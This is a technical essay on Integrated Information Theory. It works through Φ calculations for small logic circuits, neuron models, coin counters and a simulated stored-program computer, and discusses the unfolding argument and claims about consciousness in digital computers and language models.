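Virmani and Nagaraj's highest average Φ, 3.0, belongs to the triangle of three XOR gates. Its Φ is 1.875 in four states, as in PyPhi's example, and 4.125 in the four states it can never enter. The wiring is the same as in PyPhi's example, so it does not explain the higher values. Virmani and Nagaraj knowingly counted the unreachable states, giving every state equal weight as a possible starting point.

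IIT 3.0 can still assign concepts in such a state, because each pair of gates could be in its present state even though all three could not. The three pairs contribute 1.875 in every state of the XOR triangle, and single gates have no effects. The extra 2.25 therefore seems to come from the group of three. Because that group's present state has no possible cause, the extra value is of little use for describing the circuit.

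Of the 80 combinations of network and state in the survey, 28 are unreachable. All eleven values above 4 come from these 28. The last column below gives Virmani and Nagaraj's averages recalculated without the unreachable states.

| Gates A, B, C | Unreachable states | Highest Φ in a reachable state | Mean Φ, all states | Mean Φ, reachable states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, XOR, XOR | 001, 010, 100, 111 | 1.875 | 3.00 | 1.88 |
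| XOR, XOR, OR | 010, 100 | 3.229 | 2.57 | 2.03 |
| XOR, XOR, AND | 011, 101 | 3.229 | 2.57 | 2.03 |
| OR, OR, XOR | 001, 010, 100 | 2.500 | 1.70 | 1.01 |
| AND, AND, XOR | 010, 100, 111 | 2.042 | 1.42 | 1.01 |
| OR, AND, XOR | 010, 011 | 1.917 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| AND, AND, OR | 010, 100, 110 | 0.383 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| OR, OR, AND | 001, 011, 101 | 0.383 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| AND, AND, AND | 011, 101, 110 | 0.500 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
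| OR, OR, OR | 001, 010, 100 | 0.500 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Virmani and Nagaraj conclude that average Φ rises with the entropy of the gates' outputs. With random inputs, an XOR gate has an output entropy of 1 bit, while AND and OR gates have about 0.81 bits because one output is three times as common as the other. After the correction, the pattern still broadly holds, since every triangle with an XOR gate has a higher average than every triangle without one. The exception is the triangle of three XOR gates, which falls from first place to third, behind the two triangles that combine two XOR gates with an AND or OR gate.

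The survey also shows that mixing gate types does not by itself produce a high Φ. The triangle with one gate of each type ranks sixth. Among the four-gate networks that Virmani and Nagaraj compare, the one with two OR gates and two AND gates has an average Φ of 0.119. Replacing one AND gate with an XOR gate raises the average to 0.325, and replacing both raises it to 2.083, though the last network has only two types of gate. These averages include unreachable states.

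Virmani and Nagaraj consider the variation between states a defect that makes Φ unreliable, and they propose a compression-based measure that hardly varies with the state. To compute it, they feed one gate a random sequence and then a constant one, and compare how hard the other gates' outputs are to compress. IIT's proponents would not accept this as a repair, because they intend Φ to describe a system's experience in its present state. The survey's values also need care because they describe all three gates together. The OR, AND and XOR triangle has a Φ of only 0.25 in state 001, but in that state A and C form a COPY loop with a Φ of 1. This pair is the complex, so the complex changes at each step in IIT 3.0 as well.

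### The triangle built from model neurons

Danilczuk, Pokropski and Suffczynski (2026), in *The integrated information Φ of an integrate and fire network*, rebuilt the triangle from simulated neurons. An integrate-and-fire neuron adds its inputs to a voltage that leaks away over time. When the voltage meets the firing condition, the neuron fires and returns to rest. At each step, the new voltage is

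V(t) = V(t − 1) + (Δt ÷ τ) × [V_rest − V(t − 1)] + sum of the weights of the inputs that just fired

Here Δt is one time step, and the time constant τ sets how slowly the voltage leaks. If τ equals one step, nothing remains of the old voltage, and the neuron responds only to its latest inputs. The resting voltage is 0. The OR neuron fires at 50 millivolts or more, the AND neuron at 100 or more, and the XOR neuron at 50 or more but below 100. The XOR neuron's upper limit is unusual, but Danilczuk and colleagues cite evidence that some human neurons can perform XOR through electrical activity in their dendrites.

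When each input contributes 50 millivolts and τ equals one step, the neurons behave exactly as the three gates. Their Φ values match those from PyPhi's online interface in all six reachable states: 0.667 in 000 and 111, 0.25 in 001 and 110, 1.817 in 101, and 1.917 in 100. The interface does not analyze 010 and 011, which it labels impossible. The older version of PyPhi that Virmani and Nagaraj used gave both states a Φ of 1. The agreement confirms that the simulation and its transition table are correct, but it is not independent evidence for the theory, because the same table must yield the same Φ.

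Danilczuk and colleagues then varied the weights. Φ is zero at 12.5 and 25 millivolts, and again at 100. In the case without leftover voltage, the firing conditions explain why:

| Weight of each input (mV) | OR neuron fires with | AND neuron fires with | XOR neuron fires with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| 25 or 37.5 | both inputs | nothing | both inputs |
| 50 to 87.5 | one or both inputs | both inputs | exactly one input |
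| 100 | one or both inputs | one or both inputs | nothing |

Between 50 and 87.5 millivolts, the three neurons implement the original gates, so Φ stays constant. Outside that range, at least one neuron can never fire in response to the others, so a one-way cut through its inputs has no effect. Φ is zero at high weights because two strong inputs, or even one, push the XOR neuron past its upper limit, not because strong connections destroy integration in general.

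A smaller complex can also exist when Φ is zero for the three neurons together. At 100 millivolts, with the XOR neuron silent, the OR and AND neurons each fire whenever the other has just fired. They are two COPY gates in a loop, with a Φ of 1. Danilczuk and colleagues describe behaviour that matches this, in which the two neurons either fire together at every step or take turns, but report Φ only for all three neurons.

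The average Φ tends to rise as the time constant τ increases, mainly when τ exceeds two steps and the weights lie between 62.5 and 87.5 millivolts. Danilczuk and colleagues suggest that integrated information depends partly on how well each neuron integrates its own inputs over time. However, with weights of 50 millivolts, states 100 and 101 have a much higher Φ when τ is one step than at some longer time constants.

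These later results are less secure than the match with the gates. The analysis records only whether each neuron fired, not its leftover voltage, so the same pattern of zeros and ones can occur with different voltages and lead to different next states. Danilczuk and colleagues acknowledge that this may violate the assumption that the present state is enough to predict the next. They also built the table by starting one run of 200 steps in each of the eight states and counting which states followed which. Each row therefore averages over the voltages that occurred in those runs, whereas IIT requires the response to every state as set by an intervention. Different starting voltages could give a different Φ.

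They also tested random input to the OR neuron. When they counted the source of the random spikes as a fourth unit, Φ was always zero, because Φ is zero for any system with a unit that the rest of the system doesn't affect. When they treated the spikes as part of the OR neuron, Φ fell more often than it rose, but at one setting it increased by 420%.

Activity was a poor guide to Φ. In state 000, no neuron ever fires, yet Φ is 0.667, while some settings with complex firing patterns have a low Φ. Danilczuk and colleagues conclude that observing spontaneous brain activity is not a reliable way to estimate Φ. Three neurons are too few to establish this for brains, but the silent state shows that a recording of a network's activity can leave out what IIT measures.

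## Circuits that behave alike and score differently

A circuit's behavior also does not determine its score in IIT. Albantakis and colleagues describe three machines that turn the same inputs into the same outputs and step through equivalent sequences of internal states, yet have very different cause–effect structures. Figures in this section without a named source are hand calculations from the 2023 IIT 4.0 formulas.

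### Three coin counters

Each machine controls a tollbooth gate that opens on every eighth coin. It has three binary units, A, B and C, an input that is 1 when a coin arrives, and an output that opens the gate. The units have eight joint states, one for each count from 0 to 7. A coin moves the machine to the next state in a fixed loop, and without a coin it stays in its current state. In all three machines the loop begins 000, 100, 010. After that, the machines use different patterns of zeros and ones for the same counts because their wiring differs.

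Albantakis and colleagues analyze state 100, in which the machine has counted one coin. The names in the table are only for convenience.

| Counter | φs (ibits) | Complexes | Φ (ibits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 2 | all three units together | 21.01 |
| Sparse | 2 | all three units together | 3.64 |
| One-way | 0 | three small ones | low in each |

The rich and sparse counters are equally hard to divide, but the rich one has nearly six times the Φ. It has six of the seven possible distinctions and many relations among them, while the sparse one has fewer of both. Both counters have nonzero φs, so every unit in each can influence every other, directly or through the third.

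In the one-way counter, A sends signals to B and C but receives none back, so cutting the return path removes nothing. Complexes cannot overlap, so the counter's three complexes must each be one of its three units. In the 2022 preprint, Albantakis and colleagues counted two complexes in this machine, but their values for the other two machines were the same as now. The later change in how the method treats the past of background units probably explains the difference.

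The values of 2 ibits must be for a moment when a coin is arriving. The input is a background condition, held at its present value. Without a coin, every unit keeps its own value whatever the others are doing, so noise on the wires between them has no effect on the next step, and φs is 0 for all three machines. According to the theory, then, the rich counter is a single conscious entity only while a coin is arriving.

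### Two counters, gate by gate

Hanson and Walker (2020) had already used a tollbooth of this kind in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, and published a full set of transitions for a one-way counter. That counter starts with the same three states. The table compares it with a recurrent counter based on a shift register, a row of units that pass their values along. The recurrent counter is an illustration, not one of the published machines.

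| Coins counted | Shift-register counter (ABC) | One-way counter (ABC) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 000 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 010 | 010 |
| 3 | 101 | 110 |
| 4 | 110 | 001 |
| 5 | 111 | 101 |
| 6 | 011 | 011 |
| 7 | 001 | 111 |

In the shift-register counter, B copies A and C copies B. A takes the opposite of C, except when A is 1 and B is 0, in which case A copies C. From 000, A becomes 1 because C is 0, and the other two copy zeros, which gives 100. Now A is 1 and B is 0, so A copies C and becomes 0. B copies A's old value, 1, and C copies B's old value, 0, which gives 010.

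The one-way counter counts in ordinary binary, with the least significant digit first. A flips at every coin, B flips if A was 1, and C flips if A and B were both 1. From 000, only A flips. From 100, A flips back to 0 and B flips to 1.

This analysis assumes that a coin arrives at every step, including the step before the one analyzed. Each state then has one predecessor and one successor, and both machines have 3 ibits of cause information and 3 of effect information. They differ when their connections are cut. In the shift-register counter in state 100, replacing all of one unit's inputs from the others with noise makes its next value random. This loses 1 ibit for 2 possible connections, a ratio of 0.5. The weakest partitions cut five of the six possible connections, leaving, for example, only the wire from A to B. They lose 2 ibits, a ratio of 0.4. φs is therefore 2 ibits, the same as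 in the rich and sparse counters. A alone scores 1 and every pair scores 0, so the three units form the complex.

The one-way counter scores 0 because C feeds neither A nor B. But each unit takes its own value as an input and, with the others held fixed, either keeps or flips it, so each is a monad with a φs of 1 ibit. Their Φ values are 2 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. B's is lower because it was 0 and will be 1, so its cause and effect don't agree and form no relation. IIT 4.0 implies that this counter consists of three separate, minimal entities, not that it is wholly unconscious.

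The self-connections are necessary for holding a count until the next car arrives. In a strictly feedforward network, which has no loops, not even from a unit to itself, the effect of a coin disappears after as many steps as the longest path through the network.

Hanson and Walker built a recurrent counterpart to their one-way counter by assigning patterns to the counts at random. It runs 000, 110, 010, 101, 111, 011, 001, 100 and then returns to 000. Using PyPhi with the formulas current at the time, IIT 3.0, they found a Φ above zero in all eight states. Under the 2023 formulas, the three units form an integrated whole in only two states, 001 and 101, where their φs is 0.415 ibits. In the other six, φs is 0. In state 110, for example, noise on B's outputs doesn't change what A or C will do next.

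Assigning bit patterns to counts at random usually produces feedback between units. If 000 stands for a count of zero, there are 5,040 ways to assign the other seven patterns, and only 96 of them make all signals between units run one way.

### Relabelling a recurrent circuit

Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, describe how to find a feed-forward circuit isomorphic to a given one. The designer first divides the states into two equal groups, such that all the states in a group move to the same group at the next step. A new unit records which group the current state is in, and it needs to read only itself. The designer then halves each group in the same way to define the next unit, which needs to read only itself and the unit before it. The halving continues until every state has its own label.

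Their main example has two XNOR gates, A and B, and one XOR gate, C. An XNOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal. If each gate reads the other two, three new units, P, Q and R, can replace them. P is 1 when B and C differ, Q is 1 when A and B differ, and R has the value of C.

| ABC now | ABC next | PQR now | PQR next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 110 | 000 | 100 |
| 110 | 000 | 100 | 000 |
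| 111 | 110 | 001 | 100 |
| 001 | 000 | 101 | 000 |
| 011 | 101 | 011 | 111 |
| 101 | 011 | 111 | 011 |
| 100 | 101 | 010 | 111 |
| 010 | 011 | 110 | 011 |

The right-hand columns describe a much simpler machine, in which P flips at every step, Q keeps its value, and R copies Q. The only connection between units runs from Q to R. Hanson and Walker derive this logic, and every transition of the original has an exact counterpart in it.

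The original machine has a φs of 1.5 ibits in each of the four states it can reach, for the same reasons as the triangle of three XOR gates. The new machine has a φs of 0. Hanson and Walker call it a philosophical zombie, meaning something that behaves exactly like a conscious being but has no experience. Under IIT 3.0, the version they used, no part of the new machine is a complex. Under IIT 4.0, P and Q are monads of 1 ibit each, so the new machine contains two minimal conscious entities.

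Both machines have three units and eight states, so feedback doesn't save any memory here. Φ therefore can't be defended in this case as a measure of how efficiently a system performs its function. Hanson and Walker argue that the two circuits differ only in the binary labels they use for the same functional states, and that no measure of consciousness should depend on such labels.

A proponent of IIT can answer that P, Q and R are different physical parts in a different circuit, not new names for A, B and C. Flipping P in the new machine changes one component, while the corresponding change in the original requires flipping both A and B. IIT defines physical existence by what happens under such interventions, so there is a principled reason to treat the machines differently. The circuits cannot show whether that difference has anything to do with experience.

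Hanson and Walker say that relabelling works only when the pattern of transitions is highly symmetric, and that some eight-state computations cannot run on three units without feedback. For the rest they use the Krohn–Rhodes theorem of 1965, by which a one-way cascade of simpler machines can imitate any finite-state machine, though the cascade may need more states. They conclude that every system with a positive Φ has a feedforward counterpart with a Φ of 0.

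That conclusion is too strong if the cascade must consist of single binary units. The eight-coin counter works because 8 is a power of 2. If a coin arrives at every step, a unit that takes input from no other unit settles into a cycle of one or two steps. The next unit's cycle is the same length or twice as long, and so on down the cascade. Every cycle length is therefore a power of 2, so no such cascade of any size can open a gate on every third coin indefinitely. A tollbooth that does this needs at least two units that feed into each other. This is consistent with the theorem, whose simpler machines may contain loops, but a loop of several units may be a complex.

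### Unfolding a circuit over time

A method that Oizumi and colleagues used in 2014 works for any recurrent circuit, but only for a fixed number of time steps. The designer makes a separate copy of every unit for every time step. The copies for step 1 take the starting values as input, the copies for step 2 take input from those for step 1, and the last layer provides the output. No unit takes input from itself or a later layer, so the network is strictly feedforward and contains no monads either.

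Unfolding the shift-register counter for eight steps takes 24 units instead of three, plus wires that bring the coin signal to each layer. The network runs out of layers at the ninth step. A designer can add more, but a network of fixed size matches the original only for a fixed number of steps.

Proponents have suggested that evolution might favour integrated brains because a feedforward brain with the same abilities would need far more neurons. However, a feedforward circuit doesn't always have to be larger. Hanson and Walker's relabelled circuits show that some recurrent circuits have feedforward counterparts of the same size that run forever, although the three-coin tollbooth does not.

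### Four parity units and a chain

Unlike the circuits so far, which are free of noise, the next two are noisy. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives this pair, which can be compared exactly. The recurrent network in the pair has four parity units. Each unit reads the other three and should output 1 when an odd number of them are 1. It gives the correct output with a probability of 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 or 0.85, depending on the unit. The network's input is the starting value of unit 1, and its output is that unit's value two steps later.

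Without noise, the output would always equal the input. The starting value of unit 1 passes through the three other units and returns to unit 1 three times, an odd number, so it survives. The starting value of any other unit returns by two routes and cancels out. With noise, the output is correct when an even number of the four units involved make errors:

probability of agreement = ½ × (1 + 0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70) ≈ 0.578

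Each factor is twice the unit's reliability minus 1. The other network is a chain in which the first unit is a coin toss and each later unit copies the one before it with a reliability of 0.697. The input is again unit 1, and the output is unit 3 two steps later. After the two copying steps, the output matches the input with probability ½ × (1 + 0.394²), also about 0.578.

The chain has a φ of 0, as every chain does. In the recurrent network, the weakest cut replaces the inputs of the least reliable unit with noise:

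φ = 0.78 × 0.80 × 0.83 × 0.85 × log₂(0.78 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.28 bits

Setting the input and reading the output at this delay cannot distinguish the networks, no matter how many trials are run. He and colleagues also state that every recurrent network has a feedforward twin with a φ of 0 and the same input–output behaviour at any chosen delay.

The phrase "at any chosen delay" matters because, four steps after the input, the recurrent network's output still agrees with it 51.2% of the time, while the chain's output agrees only at chance level. An experimenter who waited that long could separate the two from behaviour alone, but would need about 10,000 trials to reach odds of 20 to 1. Recording one interior unit would give the same odds in about 17 trials, and recording all four units in about four, even with a sensor that errs 10% of the time, according to calculations by He and colleagues.

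But partial access may not be enough to measure φ. If the experimenter cannot record one of four parity units, networks whose φ differs by as much as 1.13 bits can produce identical one-step recordings of the other three. The experimenter then has to intervene on the hidden unit.

### The proponents' reading

Albantakis and colleagues summarize the lesson of the coin counters as "being is not doing". The three machines perform the same function but differ in what they are, so on the theory's postulates they cannot have the same experience. *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity* (2021) makes the same distinction more generally: an experience corresponds to a structure that exists here and now, rather than to a process that performs a function over time.

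They conclude that if a feedforward system can reproduce any behaviour of a recurrent one, however complex, then an unconscious system can do whatever a conscious one does. They add that digital computers running programs with general intelligence might in principle emulate every human function and still experience nothing, or nothing like what people experience.

The first claim follows from feedforward networks scoring zero, at least for behaviour over a limited time. The second needs separate support because a digital computer contains many loops, and its score depends on how they are wired. The coin counters show that a machine's function does not determine its score, so a computer's intelligent behaviour is not evidence of either a high or a low score.

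### The unfolding argument

Critics start from the same pairs of circuits and reach a very different conclusion. In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues published what they called the unfolding argument, directed at IIT and at any other theory that ties consciousness to causal structure. It runs roughly as follows:

- Nobody can observe another system's experience directly. Researchers infer it from what the system reports and does, which are outputs.
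- For any recurrent network, there is a feedforward network with the same outputs for the same inputs.
- Swapping one for the other leaves the researchers' inference unchanged, but changes IIT's prediction from some consciousness to none.
- The prediction must therefore be wrong for at least one of the two networks. A defender can avoid this only by rejecting the inference for the feedforward network, and has no grounds for doing so except the theory itself.

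The theory is thus either false or untestable. Hanson and Walker's tollbooths illustrate this dilemma because they can be described at two levels. The functional level includes only the functional states, such as "three coins so far", and how they follow one another. The lower level also includes the binary pattern that stands for each state, and IIT computes Φ at this level. If researchers infer consciousness from the functional level, the two tollbooths should be equally conscious, and IIT is false. If they infer it from the binary patterns, their only reason to treat the patterns as relevant is IIT, so the test assumes the theory it is meant to check.

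Hanson and Walker also accuse proponents of switching between the two levels when convenient. Experiments on sleep and anaesthesia rely on behaviour and reports to establish who is conscious, but proponents then disregard the same kind of evidence when it comes from a feedforward system.

The tollbooth example is less convincing than the general argument. Nobody infers consciousness from the way a toll gate opens, so neither prediction conflicts with an observation. The circuits are also built from flip-flops, standard components that store one bit each, and the calculation treats each flip-flop as one unit. A real flip-flop stores its bit using gates that feed each other, so the "feedforward" tollbooth contains many small loops. IIT would require a search for the right grain before either machine could be scored.

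### Replies to the argument

Proponents can reject the premise that equal outputs always justify equal inferences. People trust one another's reports because they have similar brains, and each knows from their own case that such a brain can be conscious. That trust need not extend to a device built to produce the same words by other means. On this view, the feedforward twin would be judged by extrapolating from human brains, like the pair of COPY gates.

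This reply answers the charge that unfolding has already falsified IIT, since no experiment has replaced a person's brain with an unfolded copy. It is a weaker answer to the charge that IIT is untestable. Human experiments compare brains that differ in function as well as wiring (a sleeping person, for example, doesn't answer questions), so they don't test IIT's distinctive claim that wiring matters even when function stays the same.

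Another reply is that the argument proves too much. Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel generalized it beyond feedforward networks to any substitution that preserves a system's outputs but changes a theory's predictions. Such substitutions always exist if the theory bases its predictions on something independent of the outputs, as many theories of consciousness do. Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, reports that the main response has been to reject the conclusion because it would rule out consciousness research altogether. He considers that reason debatable, and he is right, because an unwelcome conclusion does not show which premise is false. But the response does show that IIT's rivals share the problem. According to Hoel, IIT attracts the criticism because its mathematics is unusually explicit.

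A more technical reply is that unfolding has limits. Hoel cites work by O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues, who showed that a fixed feedforward network cannot replace a recurrent network that changes its connections as it learns. The three-coin tollbooth illustrates a related limit for machines that run indefinitely. Neither limit helps much in practice, because every experiment ends. For an hour-long session, the critic needs a twin that matches the subject for only that hour, including any learning, and a large enough unfolded network would do so in principle.

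He and colleagues take a middle position. They say the unfolding argument rules out telling two implementations apart by behaviour alone, but not by other means. Their pair supports this, since a few internal recordings identify the recurrent network. But critics of IIT, who do not dispute that an engineer can find out how a network is wired, deny that anyone can find out whether the wiring makes it conscious, and recordings that reveal φ do not bear on that.

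The argument is strongest as a claim about the limits of evidence. It shows that IIT's conclusions about two functionally identical systems depend on the theory's axioms and on how proponents translate them into physical terms, and that the systems themselves provide no independent check. It does not show that feedforward systems are conscious or that IIT is false.

### Substitution and language models

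Hoel has since used this kind of argument against consciousness in large language models. He treats a theory of consciousness as a rule that predicts experiences from a system's internal workings, and compares its predictions with the experiences a researcher would infer from the system's outputs. If the predictions are independent of the outputs, some substitution will change every prediction but no inference, so the theory is false. If the predictions depend strictly on the outputs, they can never conflict with the inferences, so the theory is trivial, as is the theory that whatever acts conscious is conscious.

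He then argues that a language model is very close to systems that could not be conscious under any serious theory. A lookup table that lists an output for every possible input, or a fixed feedforward network, could replace the model without changing its behaviour. A theory under which the model is conscious is falsified by this substitution if it excludes the replacements, and is trivial if it includes them. Hoel concludes that present language models are not conscious, because no testable and non-trivial theory could count them as conscious.

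The last step of the argument is the weakest. Even if no testable theory can attribute a property to a system, the system could still have that property, unless we also assume that testable theories can cover every fact about consciousness. Someone who doubts this assumption can accept the rest of the argument and conclude only that the question has no scientific answer.

Hoel thinks humans escape the dilemma because they learn continually, whereas deployed language models keep the same connections. A theory based on learning would make predictions that are linked to behaviour but not determined by it. However, a table indexed by everything a person has ever perceived, not just the latest input, would also reproduce the effects of learning over a finite life. Humans therefore escape the dilemma only if there is a reason to exclude such a table as a substitute.

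Hoel's argument and the one from IIT both count against consciousness in present AI systems, but accepting either one means rejecting a premise of the other. Albantakis and colleagues argue that computers, because of their causal structure, do not have experiences like ours, and they accept that functionally identical systems can differ in consciousness. Hoel counts IIT among the theories that substitution has already falsified because it allows such differences.

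## A four-gate circuit and the computer that simulates it

The coin counters have their function built into their wiring, whereas an ordinary computer keeps the same wiring and runs whatever program is stored in its memory. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues worked out what IIT implies for such a computer in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024, revised March 2025). They compare pairs of systems made of two-state units. One system in each pair is a small stored-program computer that simulates the other exactly. Figures in this section without a named source are hand calculations from the 2023 formulas of IIT 4.0.

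### The circuit and the computer

The computer first simulates a circuit of four logic gates, P, Q, R and S. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) reports that the gates form a single complex with high Φ for its size. Four units can have at most 15 distinctions and 32,767 relations. *Only what exists can cause* (Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues, 2022), a paper on free will whose revised text discusses the same circuit and computer, reports that PQRS has many distinctions and relations.

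The computer has 117 units. Marshall and colleagues say its layout resembles a von Neumann architecture, the standard design in which a machine reads its instructions from memory.

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Data registers | hold the simulated state, in units called P′, Q′, R′ and S′ |
| Program and instruction registers | hold the transition table of the target circuit |
| Multiplexer | combines the simulated state with the table to find the next state |
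| Buffer units | keep the next state until the registers can load it |
| Clock and frequency dividers | determine when the registers load |

A multiplexer is a switch that passes on one of several stored values, depending on an address. Here the address is the simulated state, so if P′Q′R′S′ is 0110, the machine looks up the state that follows 0110 in PQRS. A circuit of four deterministic units has 16 states, each with a four-bit successor, so 64 bits specify it completely. A computer that can store all 64 bits can simulate any of the 2⁶⁴ possible circuits of this size without being rewired.

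The computer takes eight updates to work out one step of PQRS, and the data registers don't change until the eighth. Apart from this delay, both systems go through the same sequence of states indefinitely.

The circuit and the computer have very different IIT values. The computer as a whole has a φs of 0 and breaks up into 24 small complexes, each with few distinctions and relations and a Φ of at most 6. A ring of four ideal COPY gates, all in the same state, also has a Φ of 6. According to Tononi and colleagues, the memory registers and the clock are among the parts with a φs above zero. Marshall and colleagues say the result holds across the system's states.

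No one could have found these values by brute force, since 117 units have more than 10³⁵ possible states. The computer's structure made the analysis possible. Marshall and colleagues explain that its bottlenecks, central components through which influences between its parts must pass, allow shortcuts in the calculation.

### Why the loops do not unite the machine

The simulated state travels from the computer's data registers through the multiplexer and the buffer, then back to the registers. Because of this loop, the computer is not a feedforward network, so a φs of 0 must have another explanation.

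The clock is part of the reason. If it times the rest of the machine but receives no signal back, as in an ordinary computer, the other units cannot affect it, so the integrated information of the whole is 0 whatever those units do. The same is true of a program memory that the running machine never rewrites.

But this does not explain why the loop through the data registers fails to form a complex of its own. A miniature computer with four units shows one way this can happen. It is an illustration, much simpler than the published machine:

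| Unit | Role | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| C | clock | NOT C |
| M | program memory | M |
| D | data register | B if C is 1, otherwise D |
| B | buffer | D XOR M |

The miniature simulates a single gate that reads its own output. If M is 1, the simulated gate is a NOT gate, and if M is 0, it is a COPY gate. Each simulated step takes two updates. With M at 1, the machine runs as follows:

| Update | C | D | B |
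|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

D and B feed each other, so they form a loop on a wiring diagram. When C is 0, D will keep its value whatever B is, and noise on the wire from B to D has no effect on the next step. When C is 1, D is about to load B, so the noise does have an effect. But C was 0 one update earlier, so D's present value did not come from B, and the same noise causes no loss on the cause side. IIT requires both a cause and an effect in the same state, so the pair has a φs of 0 at every update, even though signals go round the loop indefinitely.

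D alone also scores 0, because it never keeps its value twice in a row. The only complexes are C and M, each a monad with a φs of 1 ibit and a Φ of 2, so the two units that carry out the simulation belong to no complex.

The data registers in the 117-unit machine hold their values for several updates between loads. When a register cell has just kept its value and is about to keep it again, its cause and effect both lie within itself, so it can be a monad. This fits the finding that memory registers individually have scores above zero but do not form a larger whole.

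Bottlenecks limit φs in a more general way. Suppose a system of n units has two equal halves, with only k wires running from the first half to the second. Noise on one wire can at most halve the probability of the receiving unit's state, so cutting all k wires loses at most k ibits. There are n²/4 possible connections in that direction, which gives a ratio of at most 4k ÷ n². The minimum partition has this ratio or a lower one, and no partition can cut more than n(n − 1) connections. Therefore

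φs ≤ (4k ÷ n²) × n(n − 1) < 4k

With a single wire in one direction between the two halves, φs stays below 4 ibits even for a million gates. This bound applies only to the system as a whole, so either half could still have a high φs if its own gates are densely connected.

### Loading another program

Findlay and colleagues had the computer simulate a second circuit, WXYZ, which has four units and implements Rule 110. This rule updates a row of cells. Each cell becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1, unless the cell and both its neighbours are 1. On a row of unlimited length, the rule can carry out any computation.

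WXYZ has a substantially different cause–effect structure from PQRS, but the computer's structures remain, in Marshall and colleagues' words, "simple and stereotyped". They call this a double dissociation because two systems with the same function can have different structures, and one machine can perform different functions while its structures stay much the same.

Tononi and colleagues make the stronger claim that the small structures would be the same whichever system the computer simulated. Taken literally, this is doubtful, because IIT's analysis depends on a system's current state, and loading a program changes the state of the program memory. In the miniature, switching from a NOT gate to a COPY gate changes M from 1 to 0. The cause and effect of M's only distinction then change from "M is 1" to "M is 0", so the structure is different, although the number of distinctions and the value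 of Φ stay the same.

If the clock receives no signal from the other units, the whole machine has a φs of 0 whatever program it runs, because that value depends only on the wiring. The values of the small complexes can also depend on the states of their units and of the units that feed them.

### Treating groups of gates as single units

People who use a computer think of its registers and variables, not its gates. Because IIT also considers larger units and longer time steps, one could hope to recover the structure of PQRS by grouping the computer's gates into four large units and counting eight updates as one.

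Marshall and colleagues report that the computer still fails to reproduce the target's structure at larger grains, for two reasons. The units that satisfy the theory's requirements do not correspond to the parts that matter for the simulation, and the bottlenecks again prevent a complex with a high Φ. There are more than 10¹¹⁵ ways to divide 117 units into groups, even without counting different time steps, so a claim about every possible grain needs an argument that rules out whole classes of groupings.

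Such an argument has to exclude groupings of units and updates under which the simulation reproduces the structure of its target, and the miniature has one. We can treat D and B as one large unit whose state is D's value, and look only at every second update, when C is 0. With M at 1, this unit flips each time. It has the same transition table as the simulated NOT gate, and the formulas would give it the same φs of 1 ibit and Φ of 2.

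IIT excludes this unit because D and B together have a φs of 0, and a group must be more integrated than any of its subsets to count as one unit. Marshall and colleagues defend the requirement by arguing that one should not build something with irreducible cause–effect power out of components that lack it.

The published computer's multiplexer is a further obstacle because it serves all four simulated units, and if it belongs to the large unit for P′, it cannot also belong to the one for Q′. A designer could remove this obstacle by giving each simulated unit its own lookup circuit, but the loop between each register and its buffer would still open and close with the clock.

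The negative result at larger grains therefore depends heavily on the rule about what counts as a unit. The rule is consistent with the rest of the theory, but someone who believes that software can create real causal structure has no reason outside the theory to accept it. That person could accept every value calculated for the gates and still believe that the simulated circuit exists.

### From 117 units to a processor

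Findlay and colleagues conclude that, according to IIT, a digital computer could simulate human behaviour, possibly even by simulating the neurons of a brain, without having a human's experience. The argument from their model to real hardware has several steps, with different kinds of support:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| IIT assigns scores to physical units in a state, not to programs | part of the theory |
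| One machine can run many programs on the same wiring | shown by construction, and proved for universal machines with unlimited memory |
| The 117-unit computer has a φs of 0 and only small complexes | calculated |
| Larger grains do not restore the target's structure | argued, using the theory's rule for units |
| A larger computer of the same design also has a φs of 0 | proved if no signal returns to the clock |
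| Its complexes also remain small | extrapolated |
| Real processors are similar enough for the same result to apply | extrapolated |

The first step follows from how the theory works, because Albantakis and colleagues apply its requirements to any set of physical units in a state. A program has no units of its own, so it can affect a score only through the states of the units that store it and the units they influence.

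Marshall and colleagues say that one could extend the computer to any size and complexity, and that the features that break it up would persist. This is plausible for a design that keeps one clock and adds memory. If the program memory is made of separate cells, each new cell would add one small complex. But whether every complex stays small depends on what a designer adds. A larger processor usually also has new kinds of modules, which the calculation for 117 units does not cover.

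Proponents have become more confident over time. In 2015, Tononi and Koch used the words "we suspect" when predicting that a computer would break up into many small complexes. They pointed to the small number of inputs and outputs that digital gates have. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) was still tentative, stating that a computer "would likely" not form one causal entity, whatever software it ran. In 2025, Marshall and colleagues wrote without qualification that standard digital architectures do not support a complex with a high Φ, and "therefore do not give rise to consciousness".

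Between the first and last of these statements, the study added a detailed calculation for one small machine and an argument that its design can scale. These additions support greater confidence about machines of this design, but they do not justify dropping the hedge for all standard computers. The last phrase also goes further than IIT allows, because the theory treats every complex as conscious. According to IIT, the 117-unit computer contains 24 separate and extremely simple experiences.

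Tononi and Koch's original reason is also insufficient, because some of the XOR grids that Tononi discussed with Aaronson score high even though each gate has only a few connections. The prediction has to rest on how the connections are arranged overall, especially on one-way signals and the small number of wires between modules.

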